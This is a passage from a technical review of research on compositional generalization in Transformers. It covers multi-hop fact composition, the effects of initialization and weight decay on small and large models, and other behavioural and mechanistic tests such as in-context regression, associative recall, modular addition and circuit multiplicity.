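Finding the birthplace of a novel's author also takes two steps, but the two facts may come from different places in the training data. The steps are (a, r₁) → b and (b, r₂) → c, where a is the novel, b the author, c the city, and r₁ and r₂ the relations. A network can learn all such facts and still fail on the combined question (a, r₁, r₂). Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, attribute this to a mismatch between how the network represents b as an answer and how it represents b in a question. Nothing in the training data requires the two representations to be alike.

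They tested this in a GPT-2 network by taking its internal state after it had read (a, r₁), which should represent b, and inserting it in place of b in (b, r₂). The network failed completely to produce c for combinations outside its training data. This supports the diagnosis directly, since the second step failed when given the result of the first.

Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds the example b → b to the training data for each intermediate item b. The training data still contained no two-step questions. When each first item a had only one relation, and so only one two-step answer, three modern types of twelve-layer Transformer answered nearly all of these questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose from one to nine. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results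 on anchor pairs.

When the researchers kept the bridge for only some of the intermediate items, accuracy roughly matched the share they had kept. This suggests that the network did not learn a general rule that questions and answers share a form, because such a rule would have carried over to the remaining items.

### A bridge that leads to a shortcut

Correct answers might suggest that the network now finds b and then c. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that the bridge creates a direct link from a to c. They show this in a very simple model that adds up one list of scores for each token in the question. The score of c for a two-step question is

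W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c),

where W(a, c) is the score that a gives to c. With one relation for each step, the last two terms are the same whatever a is. Only W(a, c) can select the right answer, and b doesn't appear in the calculation at all.

Training with the bridge gives each b a high score for itself and for its own c. Each a also needs a high score for its b. Gradient descent favours solutions in which rows of the table share structure, so a's row takes on part of b's pattern, including the high score for c. Lin and colleagues prove that this is enough for the simple model to give correct two-step answers when the set of items is sufficiently large, and that without the bridge it gets every two-step answer wrong. Their proof covers only the case with one relation for each step.

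GPT-2's scores had a similar structure, and its accuracy fell along with the simple model's as relations were added. With several relations, each a has several possible answers, so a direct link from a no longer determines the right one. The shortcut is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-2 as well, though the evidence is a resemblance between two models. With stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, GPT-2's internal states for (a, r₁) moved closer to those for b, which looks more like a genuine first step, though this evidence is also descriptive.

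The simple model also failed on three-step questions when it trained only on single facts and bridges. It succeeded after the researchers added two-step examples, which provided the links from a to c and from b to the final answer. A network that had learned to repeat a general step would not have needed those examples.

### Independent evidence on unwritten steps

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) supports the theory behind the bridge. In its simplified setting, the bridge is necessary for two-step answers, and it works by aligning the representations of a and b. Without the bridge, these representations stay almost perpendicular.

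Changing the network can apparently have the same effect. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose intermediate item never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard Transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then designed three versions of a network that runs the same layers twice and converts the intermediate result back into an ordinary token embedding before the second pass. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when training covered only the answers. Both remedies put the result of the first step into a form that the second step can use.

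But when Zhang and Chen trained these networks to predict every token, accuracy on the two-step questions rose and then declined. The networks still recalled both facts, and the decline came from the second step. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* had found that predicting every token favours composition on anchor pairs, so the effect of training this way seems to depend on the task.

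Language models often show the same failure to use a fact they have recalled. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate item but often failed to apply it in the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers often don't use an intermediate item that earlier layers have retrieved correctly.

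The evidence conflicts on how models reach the answer when they succeed. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs of items linked by an unstated third, and the model did well after 20 examples. Its internal states suggested that it worked out the linking item first. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer of a model than the intermediate item. That order is hard to reconcile with two successive steps, but would be expected from a direct link.

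So far, making models larger has helped only a little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens of general text, and tested them on birth years. Every model scored at least 99.1% on one-step questions. On two-step questions most were close to guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Tian and colleagues' three-layer networks scored 99.6% on three-step chains after training only on such chains, so the larger models are unlikely to be failing for lack of depth. Predicting general text may depend too little on this skill for them to learn it.

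## Whether the findings hold in full-size language models

Findings from anchor functions could carry over to large language models if a large model contains the same mechanism or if a training choice has the same effect on it. The evidence for a shared mechanism is a set of attention maps from Llama 2 that look similar, but heads with similar maps may not perform the same computation. The evidence on training choices is better and extends to models with 2.4 billion parameters. Strong weight decay improves language models of that size, but smaller starting weights seem to add little once the decay is strong.

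### Shifts and broadcasts in Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the text "My name is John. What is my name? Your name is" and plotted its attention weights. One head in the second layer performs a shift, and one in the 29th layer performs a broadcast, in which many positions attend to the same token. In their other examples, too, shifts occur mostly in early layers and broadcasts mostly in late ones. They call the model "Llama2-6B", a size that Meta never released. It was probably the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

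That makes 1,024 heads, enough to find examples of almost any simple pattern. Zhang and colleagues call both patterns common but don't count them. Even a common pattern can have several uses. For example, attending to the previous token helps a model put together words that span several tokens or continue a repeated phrase.

Attention sinks make broadcasts even harder to interpret. Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. When a head has nothing useful to add, it often puts most of its weight on a single token, usually the first in the text, which the mask leaves visible to every position. The value vector there tends to be very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the other positions. On an attention map, a sink appears as one bright column, just like the broadcast that carries the answer in the anchor network.

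The text about John also repeats the words "name is", so an induction head could find the name as well. The three explanations predict different maps:

| Explanation | Positions that attend | Token they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, as in the anchor network | All positions after "John" | "John" |
| Induction head | Mainly the final "is" | "John" |
| Attention sink | Nearly all positions | Usually the first token |

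Zhang and colleagues don't discuss which token the head in the 29th layer attends to. Adding an unrelated sentence before the text would help distinguish a sink from a broadcast, because a sink would usually stay on the first token while a broadcast would move with the name.

They also suggest that the similar broadcasts in late layers explain why deleting several of these layers hardly affects a language model's performance. Attention sinks would explain this at least as well, since removing heads that contribute almost nothing has little effect. Two layers with similar attention maps are also not necessarily interchangeable, because their value matrices and feed-forward parts can differ.

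To find out what the late head does, researchers could run the model once with "John" and once with "Mary", then replace the head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If the answer changes to "Mary", the head carries the name. If it doesn't, another head may carry the name too, so they would need to repeat the test with groups of heads. For the early head, they could install an exact shift by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did in the anchor network, and then a wrong one for comparison.

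The earlier experiments that switched off induction heads in language models show that such tests are feasible. Induction heads usually depend on previous-token heads, so the damage in those experiments is indirect evidence that shifts matter in language models, but it provides no support for the broadcast.

### Small language tasks

Zhang and colleagues found the three phases in a network with the design of GPT-2, with ten layers and ten heads. But they started it from random weights and trained it only on anchor sequences. Its success on the missing pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) therefore extends the findings to a deeper network, but doesn't show whether they hold in one that has learned a language.

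They then trained networks of this design on tasks closer to language:

| Task | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Commands such as "jump twice" and the resulting actions, with "turn left" only on its own | Longer commands that contain "turn left" |
| COGS | Sentences and a formal notation of their meaning | Familiar sentence patterns with different words, and new patterns |
| PrOntoQA | Made-up facts about categories and chains of reasoning from them | Judging category relations, where guessing gives 50% |
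| Addition | Sums of numbers from 0 to 999, except those where both are from 400 to 600 | The excluded sums |

On SCAN and COGS, networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than networks with large starting weights and weak decay, whatever the amount of training data. The COGS result is the closest to the anchor experiments. With 20,000 training examples, both kinds of network scored over 99% on familiar patterns but differed clearly on new ones, so, as with anchor pairs, a test on familiar patterns alone would not have shown the difference.

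On PrOntoQA, the network with larger weights (γ = 0.5, weight decay 0.01) first took longer to fit the data as the training set grew, then less time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it memorizes a small dataset, which takes longer as the dataset grows, and switches to learning the rule when there is too much to memorize. Networks with smaller weights and stronger weight decay learned faster and generalized better from the same amount of data.

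These comparisons changed the starting weights and the weight decay together, so they can't show which made the difference. Addition is a partial exception, because Zhang and colleagues not only trained models from scratch but also fine-tuned the published GPT-2, which fixes the starting weights. Any difference between the fine-tuning runs must come from weight decay, and they report that strong decay generally helped there too.

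### Ali's test on SCAN

Ali tried a different version of SCAN, in which the training data contain "jump" only on its own and the test contains commands such as "jump twice" and "run and jump". The network had two layers and a width of 32, because at width 64 it memorized the training data within 1,500 steps. Ali compared no weight decay, early decay, decay in the middle of training and constant decay. The network never produced a completely correct sequence of actions in the test under any of these settings. At the end of training, it got 49% of tokens right without decay and 55–57% with decay.

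The "jump" version is harder than the "turn left" version. The command "walk left" means turning left and then walking, so a network that never sees "turn left" in a longer command still learns to produce the left turn as part of a longer answer. But the action for "jump" occurs in training only as a complete answer, so success on "turn left" doesn't imply success on "jump".

Ali concludes that ordinary two-layer Transformers don't reach the compositional solution on this version under any schedule of weight decay that the experiment covered. The experiment covered very little, however. It used a single starting scale, equivalent to about γ = 0.56 in Zhang and colleagues' notation, which is close to the common default. The decay was also extremely weak. By the published update rule, decay in the middle of training shrinks the weights by a total fraction of

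0.0001 × 0.01 × 6,000 = 0.006,

or 0.6%, a tenth of the amount in Ali's experiments with anchors. The failure is thus poor evidence against small starting weights or strong decay. Ali also calls it consistent with earlier results for Transformers, but the 2018 study cited for this tested recurrent networks.

### Training on every token

*Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* compares training on every token with training only on the final answer, the usual method for anchor networks. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters from scratch on PrOntoQA. The model trained only on answers stopped improving at about 80%. The one trained on every token learned more slowly but reached 100%.

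The researchers also built a version in which the same question has different answers depending on the facts before it. They trained the models on one answer to each question and tested them on the other. Both models did well at first, but the one trained only on answers then began to memorize which answer went with which question, and its test accuracy fell. The other stayed close to 100% for much longer. On questions about words that never occurred in a training question, the answer-only model scored about 70% and the other nearly 100%. That result is for one-step reasoning, and both models struggled with two steps.

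The advantage extended to several other reasoning tasks but mostly disappeared in text classification. It also nearly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model. They recommend training only on the answers when fine-tuning.

According to the paper, the benefit comes from noise, because training on unpredictable tokens steers the model away from fragile solutions. This is plausible for anchor sequences, where most tokens are random numbers and there is little else to learn from them. In PrOntoQA, though, names and categories recur within each text, so predicting every token may also teach the model to look up information from earlier in the text. Replacing the extra targets with random tokens could separate the two effects.

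Whatever the cause, the finding limits what one can infer from anchor networks about starting weights in language models. The starting weights of the models trained on PrOntoQA had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common default that corresponds to about γ = 0.59 at GPT-2's width. Training on every token was enough to reach 100% without unusually small starting weights. Language models are already trained on every token, so they may have less to gain from smaller starting weights than anchor networks do.

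### Pretraining with controlled complexity

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, tested both settings in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They trained models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters, using Meta's Llama design. At each size, they compared a model with γ = 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.1 to one with smaller starting weights (γ = 1 for the 0.9-billion model and γ = 0.58 for the larger one) and a weight decay of 1. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on example instructions and answers.

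The second model scored higher on nearly all of the 15 benchmarks. These are its average gains in percentage points, calculated from the published scores:

| Parameters | Pretraining text | Gain before fine-tuning | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600 billion tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2.4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The paper gives 4.6 instead of 4.5 because it misstates the largest single gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned 0.9-billion-parameter models scored 21.8% and 40.2%. The difference is 18.4 points, but the paper prints 19.4.

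The 0.9-billion-parameter models hardly differed before fine-tuning, which Hang and colleagues suggest was because their pretraining text was of poor quality. The benchmarks may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Both models scored about 2% on GSM8K and about 25% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which guessing among the four options would also score about 25%. The results for the 2.4-billion-parameter models are more convincing because the gain appeared before fine-tuning.

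But a model can score higher on these benchmarks without getting better at composition. After fine-tuning, the larger model gained 11 points on GSM8K, which requires several steps of reasoning, but only 1 point on MATH, which has harder maths problems. On MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, it gained 4 points, more than its average gain. Zhang and colleagues had warned that favouring rules might weaken a model's memory for facts, but these results show no sign of that. The gains look more like a general improvement than a shift from memorizing to composing.

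Other pretraining experiments measured only how well a model predicts text. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on 40 billion tokens of computer code, with or without Wikipedia. Smaller starting weights gave better predictions on both datasets. Hang and colleagues also found better predictions with small starting weights and strong weight decay in models of 50 to 800 million parameters. But these models trained on at most 1.4 billion tokens, which is less than two tokens per parameter for the largest, compared with more than 400 for the 2.4-billion-parameter models.

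### Weight decay makes most of the difference

Hang and colleagues varied the two settings separately in 15 models with 180 million parameters, each trained on 40 billion tokens. The average benchmark scores were:

| Weight decay | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

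Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 at γ = 0.5 adds 3.3 points, while raising γ from 0.5 to 1 at a decay of 0.1 adds half a point. With a decay of 1, the starting weights make almost no difference, and the smallest ones have the lowest score. Starting weights much larger than the default lower the score when decay is weak or absent, which agrees with the anchor experiments, but the benefit of going below the default hardly appears.

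The size of the trained weights suggests why. Hang and colleagues found that with a decay of 1, models ended up with similarly small weights whatever their starting scale. If the decay works as in standard AdamW, each step at the peak learning rate of 0.001 shrinks every weight by 0.1%. Without updates from the data to offset this, a weight would halve in about 700 steps, so the starting scale would soon stop mattering.

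The results for the 2.4-billion-parameter models suggest the same. Hang and colleagues also trained one with γ = 1 and a decay of 1, but its loss kept jumping during training, so they settled on γ = 0.58. The two models' starting weights differ by a factor of about 30, yet their average scores after fine-tuning are 50.4 and 50.9. The model with weak decay averages 47.5, and its starting weights are only about twice as large as those at γ = 0.58. If a factor of 30 changes the score by half a point, a factor of two is unlikely to explain a gap of more than three points. This isn't conclusive, because Hang and colleagues didn't train a 2.4-billion model with γ = 0.5 and a decay of 1, and half-point differences could be chance.

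In the models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters, the query and key matrices were more condensed with small weights and strong weight decay, as in the anchor networks. This is the closest match so far between small and large models. But Ali's results showed that condensation alone isn't evidence of composition.

### A theory about the wrong setting

Hang and colleagues explain the improvement with a rough calculation about initialization. They describe a trained network as a collection of circuits, where circuit i has a strength cᵢ and does its work in Lᵢ layers. They then assume that training picks the collection that fits the data with the smallest value of

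(Σᵢ (cᵢ rᴸⁱ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

where r is a number well above 1 and p is smaller for smaller starting weights. A large p mainly penalizes the deepest circuit, while a small p also penalizes having many circuits.

Suppose r = 9, all strengths are 1, and either one two-layer circuit or fifty one-layer circuits can fit the data. The two-layer circuit has a penalty of 9² = 81 for any p. The fifty one-layer circuits have a total penalty of 9 × √50 ≈ 64 when p = 2, so training favours them. When p = 1, their total penalty is 9 × 50 = 450, so training favours the two-layer circuit. Small starting weights would thus favour a few multi-step rules over many memorized cases.

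The calculation matches the anchor results, where small weights favour four operations over ten stored totals. But its main assumption has been proved only for simple two-layer networks with large starting weights. The calculation also leaves out weight decay, which accounts for most of the improvement in the language models, so the language-model results give it little support.

### An independent test

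Several members of the Shanghai group co-wrote the pretraining study, so it isn't an independent replication. A new team could train four models, one for each combination of two starting scales and two strengths of decay, and repeat each run to measure chance variation.

Researchers could put an anchor function into a language model's pretraining text. Made-up verbs could stand for simple operations and appear in many pairs, with some pairs held back for the test. Unlike GSM8K or MMLU, this test would directly measure whether a model trained on ordinary language can combine two operations that never appeared together in its training text.

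## Anchor functions compared with other behavioural tests

Anchor functions are one of several kinds of test that use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. They are unusually good at showing which of two rules a network applies to a new case, because researchers can design the training data so that the rules give different answers. Some other tests are closer to ordinary language, and some have led to more exact accounts of how networks work internally.

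| Test | Do researchers know the true rule? | Is the test data certainly new? | Where does the model get the rule? | Can answers separate rival solutions? | Is it close to language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor functions | Yes | Yes | Weights, in most tasks | Yes, if the rivals predict different answers | No |
| Functions shown by examples | Yes | Yes, apart from a negligible chance | Prompt | Yes, with altered prompts | No |
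| Associative recall | Yes | Yes | Prompt | Rarely | Partly |
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Weights | Not if both are always right | No |
| Chains of separate facts | Yes | Yes | Both | Partly, since the model writes out each step | Partly |
| Altered questions for finished models | Usually | No | Both | Partly | Yes |

### Functions that the model learns from its prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a Transformer on prompts of the form

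(x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query),

where the correct answer is f(x_query). Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and f(x) = w·x for a list of 20 hidden weights w that changes with every prompt. The network therefore can't store the function in training. It has to store a procedure for working out the function from the examples.

The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for this problem, has no error with 20 or more examples, because 20 equations determine the 20 unknowns.

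Garg and colleagues could rule out memorization by comparing the network's error with the lowest error that memorization would allow. The network was trained on 32 million different w's. If it had stored them all and always used the best one, its error would still have been about 0.2, higher than its actual error. When they trained a network on only 10,000 w's, the best stored one would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did nearly as well as before. Anchor experiments have no equivalent calculation that excludes a whole class of memorizing solutions at once.

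Altered prompts can also help distinguish between other explanations of a network's behaviour. In one test, each input coordinate had the same sign in all the examples, so the final input usually lay far from them. The error after 40 examples was 0.004, much lower than a network would get by copying the answers of the most similar examples. But when the researchers tripled the size of all the inputs, the error rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact. So the network closely matches least squares on ordinary prompts but has not learned it in general.

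With fewer than 20 examples, many functions fit the prompt, much as several rules fit the training data for an unseen anchor pair. But the researchers drew w from a known distribution, so there is a best guess, and the network's answers came close to it. There is no such best guess for an unseen anchor pair, because the set-up doesn't assign a probability to each rule.

The network also learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees. Its answers are more accurate than those of the standard methods, but they give little idea of how it reaches them.

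These tests reveal less than anchor functions do about how a network combines rules it learned separately. A later paper, *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), comes somewhat closer to testing this. Its inputs first go through a fixed transformation, which the network can learn in its weights, and then through a linear function that the network must work out from the prompt.

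### Associative recall and the reading-comprehension task

In associative recall, the model looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last item. The sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" ends with a C, so the answer is 3. The reading-comprehension task that Zhang and colleagues designed is almost identical. In (5, 42, 2, 77, 8, 31, 1, 64, 2), the last number repeats the anchor 2, so the answer is 77. The anchors range from 1 to 8 and the other numbers from 20 to 100. A four-layer Transformer needed only 1,000 training sequences to generalize.

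Zhang and colleagues used the modular-residue split for this task, but they don't list the remainders. If the rule is the same as in the identity task, the key items in positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 have remainders of 0, 2, 4 and 6 in the test. Every key item in the test would then be even, so half of the range would go untested.

In another version, the match is only approximate. The sequence lists four numbers, each followed by an anchor, and ends with a fifth number. The answer is the anchor that follows whichever of the four numbers is closest to the fifth. To find it, the network has to learn the order of the numbers. The researchers trained it on 30,000 sequences.

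Associative recall has the best evidence of a link to language. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and others used gated convolutions, which mix information from different positions with filters that don't depend on the input. The attention models predicted text better. On average, 82% of the difference came from tokens that completed a pair of words that had already appeared in the same text, although these were only 6.4% of all tokens. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model twenty times its size.

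This was surprising because gated convolutions had scored perfectly on earlier artificial recall tests. Those tests had a single question, always in the same place, and often used fewer than 50 different tokens. Ordinary text requires many look-ups at varying distances with a large vocabulary. A version of the test with several questions per sequence reproduced the difference between the designs.

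The reading-comprehension task has the same weaknesses as the earlier tests. It has one question, always at the end, and only 89 different tokens. A network that solves it might still be poor at recall in real text. The same doubt applies to the other tasks, because nobody has measured how well scores on any anchor function predict a language model's performance.

Two designs can also get similar scores in different ways. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small networks on sequences with 32 letter-number pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They then changed the letter in front of the correct number, so that the network could no longer find the answer. Finally, they restored the original information between the first and second layers, at one position only. The table gives the average probability of the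 correct answer for the widest networks:

| Design | Original input | Letter changed | Restored at the number | Restored at the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

After the Transformer's first layer, the number's row already contains the letter before it, as with the shift in the identity task. The same is true of Based, a design that combines short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. In Mamba, the first layer already moves the result to the final position. Zhang and colleagues reported no such replacement test for the broadcast.

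The test changes rows between layers, so it can't show what happens within a layer. At first, Mamba seemed to retrieve the number without linking it to its letter. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues intervened inside the layer, they found that its convolution makes the link. Mamba learned almost nothing when the convolution covered only one token instead of two. Interventions on the two-anchor task also showed that Mamba relied on its convolution.

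### Modular addition: two methods with the same answers

Addition modulo 59 has only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Even then, they can't tell from the answers how the network calculates. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two methods that both reach 100% accuracy.

Both methods place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The Clock method adds the two angles, as one does when working out that a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. It gives each possible answer c the score

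cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The Pizza method takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and works out the sum from its direction. The scores are then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre, and its direction gives almost no information about the sum. A network can compensate by using several circles with different values of k, since two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles got 100%.

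Transformers that give the same answers can still score them differently. For models that add two numbers, a and b, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among sums with the same a − b, relative to its variation across all sums. This ratio is near 0 if the score depends only on a − b, and near 1 if a − b makes no difference. It was 0.85 for a Transformer with ordinary attention, which they classed as Clock, and 0.17 for one that always gave both numbers equal attention, which they classed as Pizza.

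Composition and symmetry in the anchor experiments are different rules, so a suitable question can distinguish them, whereas Clock and Pizza are two ways of computing the same rule and give the same answer to every question. Researchers have learned more about this second kind of difference from modular addition than from anchor functions, because in modular addition they can write down a formula for every score and compare it with the network's. In one Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of each main circle, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

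Anchor experiments mostly ignore the scores, but could use them in a similar way. Suppose a network outputs 40 for the key item 50 and the anchors 4 and 3. If 44 regularly had the second-highest score, the network would probably have partly learned the symmetric rule as well.

Researchers now disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are two different methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, consider both to be versions of a single, more abstract method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91. For example, 10 is the only such number with remainders of 3 and 10. In the network, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together identify it.

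In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same filled disc in its first layer as in the Pizza network's, whereas the Clock method would produce only the edge of a circle. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. This is good evidence about the first layer, but the final scores still differ (0.85 and 0.17), so the two networks may share a first step and differ later.

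The new view has not replaced the old one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock method. Experts disagree even about how a network that adds two numbers works, and the published account of the anchor network rests on far fewer measurements, so it should count as provisional.

### Facts that never occur together in training

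In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained Transformers on short pieces of a chain and tested them on the whole chain. They call the task "Fragmented at Training, Chained at Testing", or FTCT. Each letter's value depends on the value of the letter before it in the chain. For example, B might be A + 1 and C might be B + 2. A training sequence mixes a few letters from the chain with unrelated letters that have random values. In the sequence A = 100, Z = 3, B = 101, H = 1, the unrelated letters are Z and H.

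In the test, the prompt usually includes one or more worked examples of the full chain, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103. It then gives A = 105, and the model has to continue with B = 106 and C = 108. With chains of five letters and training pieces of up to three, the results for the best number of examples were:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Chains entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
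| 2 | 1 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |

The model has to write down B before it calculates C, so training covers the intermediate step. This avoids a serious problem with two-anchor tasks, where the training data don't determine that step.

For the same reason, FTCT is a weaker test of composition. The model never has to apply two operations without writing the result in between, and it has practised each individual step in training. It also relies on a worked example in the prompt for the order of the steps. Without one, it still calculated values correctly but almost never produced the letters in the right order, because unrelated letters can appear anywhere in the training sequences, which makes the next letter hard to predict.

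The test is also easier than the training data in one respect, because it contains no unrelated letters. The one-layer network with two heads ordered the letters correctly 13.8% of the time on training-type sequences but 77.6% of the time on the complete chains. A high score on new data therefore doesn't always mean that a model has generalized to something harder.

Yin and Wang found that performance depends on the length of the training pieces relative to the whole chain. The models did poorly when this ratio was below 0.3 and well when it was 0.3 or higher, so pieces of three letters could be enough for a chain of ten. Anchor experiments have so far used pairs, so they can't provide a comparable measurement. Training on pairs and testing on three or four anchors in a row would provide one.

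### Altered questions for finished models

Researchers can also change a detail in a familiar question so that the familiar answer is wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with eleven tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A model that has learned how carrying works should get both right, while one that relies on common sums should do much worse in base 9. The researchers also checked whether the model understood the changed condition, so that they wouldn't mistake a misunderstanding for a failure to reason.

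McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, kept the task the same and varied how likely the answer was. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a model that applied it reliably would have scored equally well on both.

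GPT-4 may still have had some grasp of the rule. It could have applied the rule with some mistakes and then corrected the result towards familiar phrases, which would help only with probable messages. Testing whether it did requires control over what the model has learned. The figures are also from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger.

The wrong total for the anchor pair (3, 4) follows the same idea, but the researchers change the training data instead of the question. They know that (4, 3) never occurred in training, whereas people outside a company usually can't check whether a finished model was trained on a certain cipher or sum in base 9. Once researchers publish altered questions, later models may also be trained on them. But altered questions test the models people actually use, with everything those models have learned. As with the experiments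 on SCAN and COGS, the closer a test is to language, the harder it is to tell which rule a correct answer supports.

### When looking inside doesn't settle it either

Researchers can't use answers to distinguish two algorithms that always agree, so they look inside the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this usually doesn't lead to a single explanation.

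Researchers trained a network on XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. They used two common strategies for explaining a network.

The first strategy is to find a part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task alone, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. An interpretation of a circuit assigned each neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

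The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. In a perfect match, changing those neurons always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match under the second strategy, and none had exactly one interpretation under the first. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations.

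These totals exaggerate the problem. The label choices for each neuron multiply, so six neurons with three acceptable labels each already give 3⁶ = 729 interpretations, though many of these would differ in only one label. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few cases to fit. An anchor network has to handle an enormous number of sequences, and far fewer simple explanations would fit them all.

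Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly, but those layers were again only three neurons wide. The problem can therefore occur inside a larger network, but the experiment doesn't show how common it is in layers of normal width.

One possible reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues grant that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Classical mechanics likewise has several formulations that make the same predictions. This reply is only partly satisfying for anchor functions, because the researchers want to know whether a network composes, and two explanations that disagree about that can't both be right on that point.

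Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria. One would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. A circuit that works alone is not necessarily the one the full network relies on, so this requirement would exclude many of the 85 circuits. Simplicity is a less useful criterion, since it's hard to justify rejecting an explanation because it needs one more neuron than another.

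Explanations that conflict at the level of single neurons may agree at a more abstract level, as McCracken and colleagues argue for the Clock and Pizza explanations of modular addition. For an anchor network, it may be enough to show that it combines information about the key item and the first anchor before the second anchor has any effect, whichever neurons are involved.

The problem also exists in a real, if old, language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched the smallest version of GPT-2 for circuits that work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 led to a circuit. Of these circuits, 48% lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. The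 median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

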